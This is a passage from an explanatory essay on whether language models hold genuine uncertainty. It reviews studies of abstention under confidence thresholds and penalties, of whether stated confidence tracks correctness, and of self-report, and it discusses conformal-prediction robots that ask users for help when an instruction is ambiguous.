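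In phase 4, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the thresholds accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the thresholds until the researchers improved the wording of the instructions. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in phase 2.

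### Penalties that make no difference

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The models tested earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and lost a stated penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 points and 99% for 100.

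The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They kept answering almost all difficult questions, however large the penalty. On a set of very hard academic questions, with penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was only 51%, and its decisions agreed with the best policy for that confidence just 19% of the time. A simple program that applied the formula to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence would have eliminated nearly all of the model's losses. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

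The probability robot would adjust to such changes, but these models behave more like Rosa's film program, which used a fixed limit regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

The two studies are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues mainly asked which questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues asked whether it declines more when the penalty for mistakes rises. A model that declined every question on which its confidence fell below its own fixed threshold would show a strong effect of confidence and no effect of penalties.

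The wording of the instructions may explain much of why GPT-4o declined more than half the questions and the newer models almost none. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) separated the effect of wording from the effect of the threshold in small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Kumaran and colleagues had made declining a numbered option in phase 2 and recommended caution, so their instructions probably contributed a lot to GPT-4o's high rate.

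Moon also found decisions that no stable level of confidence could produce under the stated rule. Without the extra line, some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered the same question at a higher one. In the worst case, 40% of a model's questions showed such reversals. Either the model's confidence changed between the two decisions or it misapplied the rule, though random variation could account for some of the reversals.

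GPT-5.6 Terra followed stated stakes closely in Smolin and Wilder's study, so stronger models may be overcoming the problem. But its decisions concerned patients, players and experiments, not whether to answer a question. Exams reward guessing when they give no credit for declining to answer, so models may have a trained habit of answering that doesn't affect their other decisions. Moon's results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 support this explanation. Both models applied a threshold fairly well when Moon gave them a probability, but they barely adjusted when they had to judge their own answers.

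### What a stated confidence reports

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that Gemma 3 27B forms a state carrying its confidence at the line break straight after its answer, before it reaches the request for a rating. The model later retrieves this state to produce the rating. When the researchers copied the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The state also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't explain. These results weaken one reason to doubt stated confidence as a guide to decisions, which is that a model might make up a percentage only when someone asks for one.

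Keeling and Street had complained that nobody could identify a mechanism connecting a model's reports with its credences. This experiment identifies part of one, at least for Gemma, but it doesn't establish whether the state at the line break is a credence.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that a language model's stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer more than an estimate of its correctness. Four models without a reasoning stage, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later they decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The design follows experiments in which rats choose whether to wait for a reward. Stated confidence predicted these later decisions better than it predicted whether the answers were right, while token probabilities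 generally predicted both about equally well. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence.

This is a problem for users who take "90%" to mean that nine out of ten such answers are right, but it is less damaging to the idea that models have credences. An overconfident person's confidence also predicts what they will do better than it predicts whether they are right, and nobody concludes that they aren't really confident. For a dispositionalist, readiness to stand by a claim is a large part of believing it. A more serious problem for that idea is that in Wang and colleagues' study this readiness hardly changed with the consequences of being wrong.

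### Information that a model contains, uses and can report

The philosopher Eno Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) helps sort these findings by distinguishing information that a system contains, information that it uses in keeping or abandoning its conclusions, and information that is available when it assesses itself. A system contains whatever someone could in principle recover by examining it. A robot that logs the moisture on the floor contains information about how far its wheel may have slipped. It uses that information if a wet floor makes it take a laser reading. Even then, the information is unavailable in its self-assessment if it reports on its own reliability using only the age of the wheel.

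Language models can also contain information about their mistakes that their self-assessments don't reflect. Agolli cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, who trained probes to detect a model's errors from its internal activity. On one set of questions, a probe scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.74. The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is evidence that models use some information of this kind.

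Evidence about self-assessment is less encouraging. Agolli also reports an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and then asked the model about its own state. Under the best conditions, the most capable models of 2025 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The ability is unreliable but real, since a model with no access to its own state should rarely name the right concept.

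Agolli argues that such a gap could make it sensible for an AI agent to keep a conclusion it judges unjustified. Suppose a generally reliable critic has warned an agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, and the reasoning was bad in 900 cases and good in 100. An internal signal, which the agent can't detect through self-assessment, is present in 95 of the good cases and 45 of the bad ones. If keeping a good conclusion earns a point and keeping a bad one loses a point, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50, while an agent that gives up all 1,000 scores 0. Agolli doesn't claim that any current system works this way.

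Such an agent would report doubt but act as if it had none. If uncertainty has to affect the whole system, as Rosa holds, the report alone wouldn't make the agent unsure. The report would matter if it led the agent to run a second check before passing on a conclusion, which is how Agolli thinks designers should use it.

A model's explanations of its choices can also misstate what drives them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between options such as two drugs. Each drug was low, medium or high in efficacy, safety and two other respects. They used each model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each factor. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the factor a model named as most important was the one that the weights showed had the most influence only 61% of the time.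 The estimated weights are imperfect, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Freedman and Toni also cite four criteria that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose for crediting a language model with beliefs. The candidate state should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know, and coherent, so that a claim and its opposite don't both come out as true. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it.

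The evidence on these criteria is uneven. Probes find accurate information, but Agolli notes that Orgad and colleagues' probes worked poorly on new sets of questions, which counts against uniformity. Gemma's response to steering is good evidence of use.

The most obvious difficulty for stated confidence is coherence. In earlier work from 2025, Freedman and Toni found that the credences models state don't satisfy basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people break these axioms too. Some weaker models' choices still varied systematically with the hidden number, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but convert them badly into numbers. A thermometer with its marks in the wrong places can still track the temperature. This defence is reasonable if the errors are regular, but it doesn't help with a model whose answers fit no single scale.

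### Robots that ask which bowl

Some robots avoid relying on a model's judgment of its own confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The program then reads the probability the model gives each option, and a rule outside the model decides which options to keep. If one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

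The rule comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the engineers want the robot to do the right thing in at least 90% of situations. They collect 99 situations for which they know the right step and record the probability the model gave that step in each one. They sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15 in a new situation.

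This works for the same reason as the range from 39 practice trips. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99, the probability of its right step is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the robot keeps the right step. If people always answer the robot's questions correctly, the robot fails only when the right step isn't among the steps it kept.

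For a success rate of 99%, the engineers would use the lowest of the 99 probabilities as the cut-off. Suppose that is 0.03.

| Instruction | Model's probabilities | Cut-off 0.15 (90% success) | Cut-off 0.03 (99% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic 0.55, metal 0.40, all others 0.05 | Asks | Asks |
| "Put the light bowl in the microwave" | Plastic 0.90, metal 0.06, all others 0.04 | Uses the plastic bowl | Asks |
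| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | Plastic 0.98, all others 0.02 | Uses the plastic bowl | Uses the plastic bowl |

The guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are. If a model gave all five options a probability of 0.2 every time, the cut-off would also be 0.2, and the robot would keep all five. It would meet its target, but it would be useless in the kitchen because it would always ask for help.

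The guarantee also covers only the average over many situations. Suppose a model always gives 0.96 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other four, and its top option is right in 92 of the 99 situations. The cut-off is then 0.96, so the robot never asks for help. It does the wrong thing about 7% of the time, which is within the 10% that the engineers allowed, but it gives no sign of uncertainty before any of those mistakes.

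Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment, because the robot's early actions affect the situations it faces later. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. They calibrated on 400 situations, and their robots needed 10 to 24% less help than robots using other methods.

Later systems keep the basic idea. *CoFineLLM* (November 2025) trains a language model specifically for this kind of planning but still calculates the cut-off from calibration data. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that helps a robot search for objects in unfamiliar places. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, other researchers separate ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks as causes of a planner's uncertainty.

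Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, make a similar distinction in a working robot. KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any step it chooses. Their system instead predicts the results of several possible movements, has one of Google's Gemini models describe those results in words, and adds the option "none of the above". If several results remain after the cut-off, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to show it how to do the task, and learns from the correction. With a single signal for uncertainty, the robot couldn't tell which kind of help it needed, just as the interval robot's engineers couldn't tell from its range whether to replace the wheel or dry the floor.

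### Whose uncertainty is it?

Ren and colleagues call the language model certain if one option is left and uncertain if there are more. Whether the model counts as certain can't depend on the model alone. Given the instruction about the light bowl, the kitchen robot acts at one cut-off and asks at the other, although the model's probabilities are the same.

The robot's question to its user depends on three things with different origins. The success rate of 90% is a tolerance, because it reflects how much failure the user accepts. The cut-off of 0.15 is the engineers' measurement of how the model's probabilities relate to the right answers. The model itself produces the probabilities of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.40 for the metal one.

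So part of the robot's caution is programmed, but the robot can still be unsure. Changing the success rate makes it more or less cautious without changing the model's probabilities, just as two parcel robots with the same range acted differently because their mistakes had different consequences.

The cut-off is also outside the language model but still part of the robot. In the robot as a whole, the two remaining options do most of what a functionalist expects of uncertainty, because they lead the robot to hold back, seek the particular information it lacks, and act on the answer. The language model alone needn't do any of this. If an engineer removed the cut-off and had the robot always take the most probable option, it would reach for the plastic bowl without asking, much as the interval robot steered by the midpoint of its range.

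A robot's questions still have to depend on the situation to count as evidence of doubt. The robot with the useless model asks just as often when there is only one bowl on the counter, so its questions aren't evidence of doubt about bowls. A better robot would stop asking when someone took the metal bowl away. It would start again if poor light made it hard to tell the bowls apart, even though the instruction was clear.

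Engineers could try to move the cut-off into the model by training it to follow stated thresholds. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to at least 93%. Training at four thresholds removed most of the cases where the model answered fewer questions at a lower threshold, but the same sentence still made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

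A cut-off outside the model is steadier, because raising the threshold never lets more answers through, but it depends on the data used to set it. When Moon set a cut-off using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than declining every question. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If the owner moves the kitchen robot to a house with unfamiliar bowls, its 90% guarantee may no longer hold, but the cut-off will stay at 0.15 until someone collects new situations and recalculates it.
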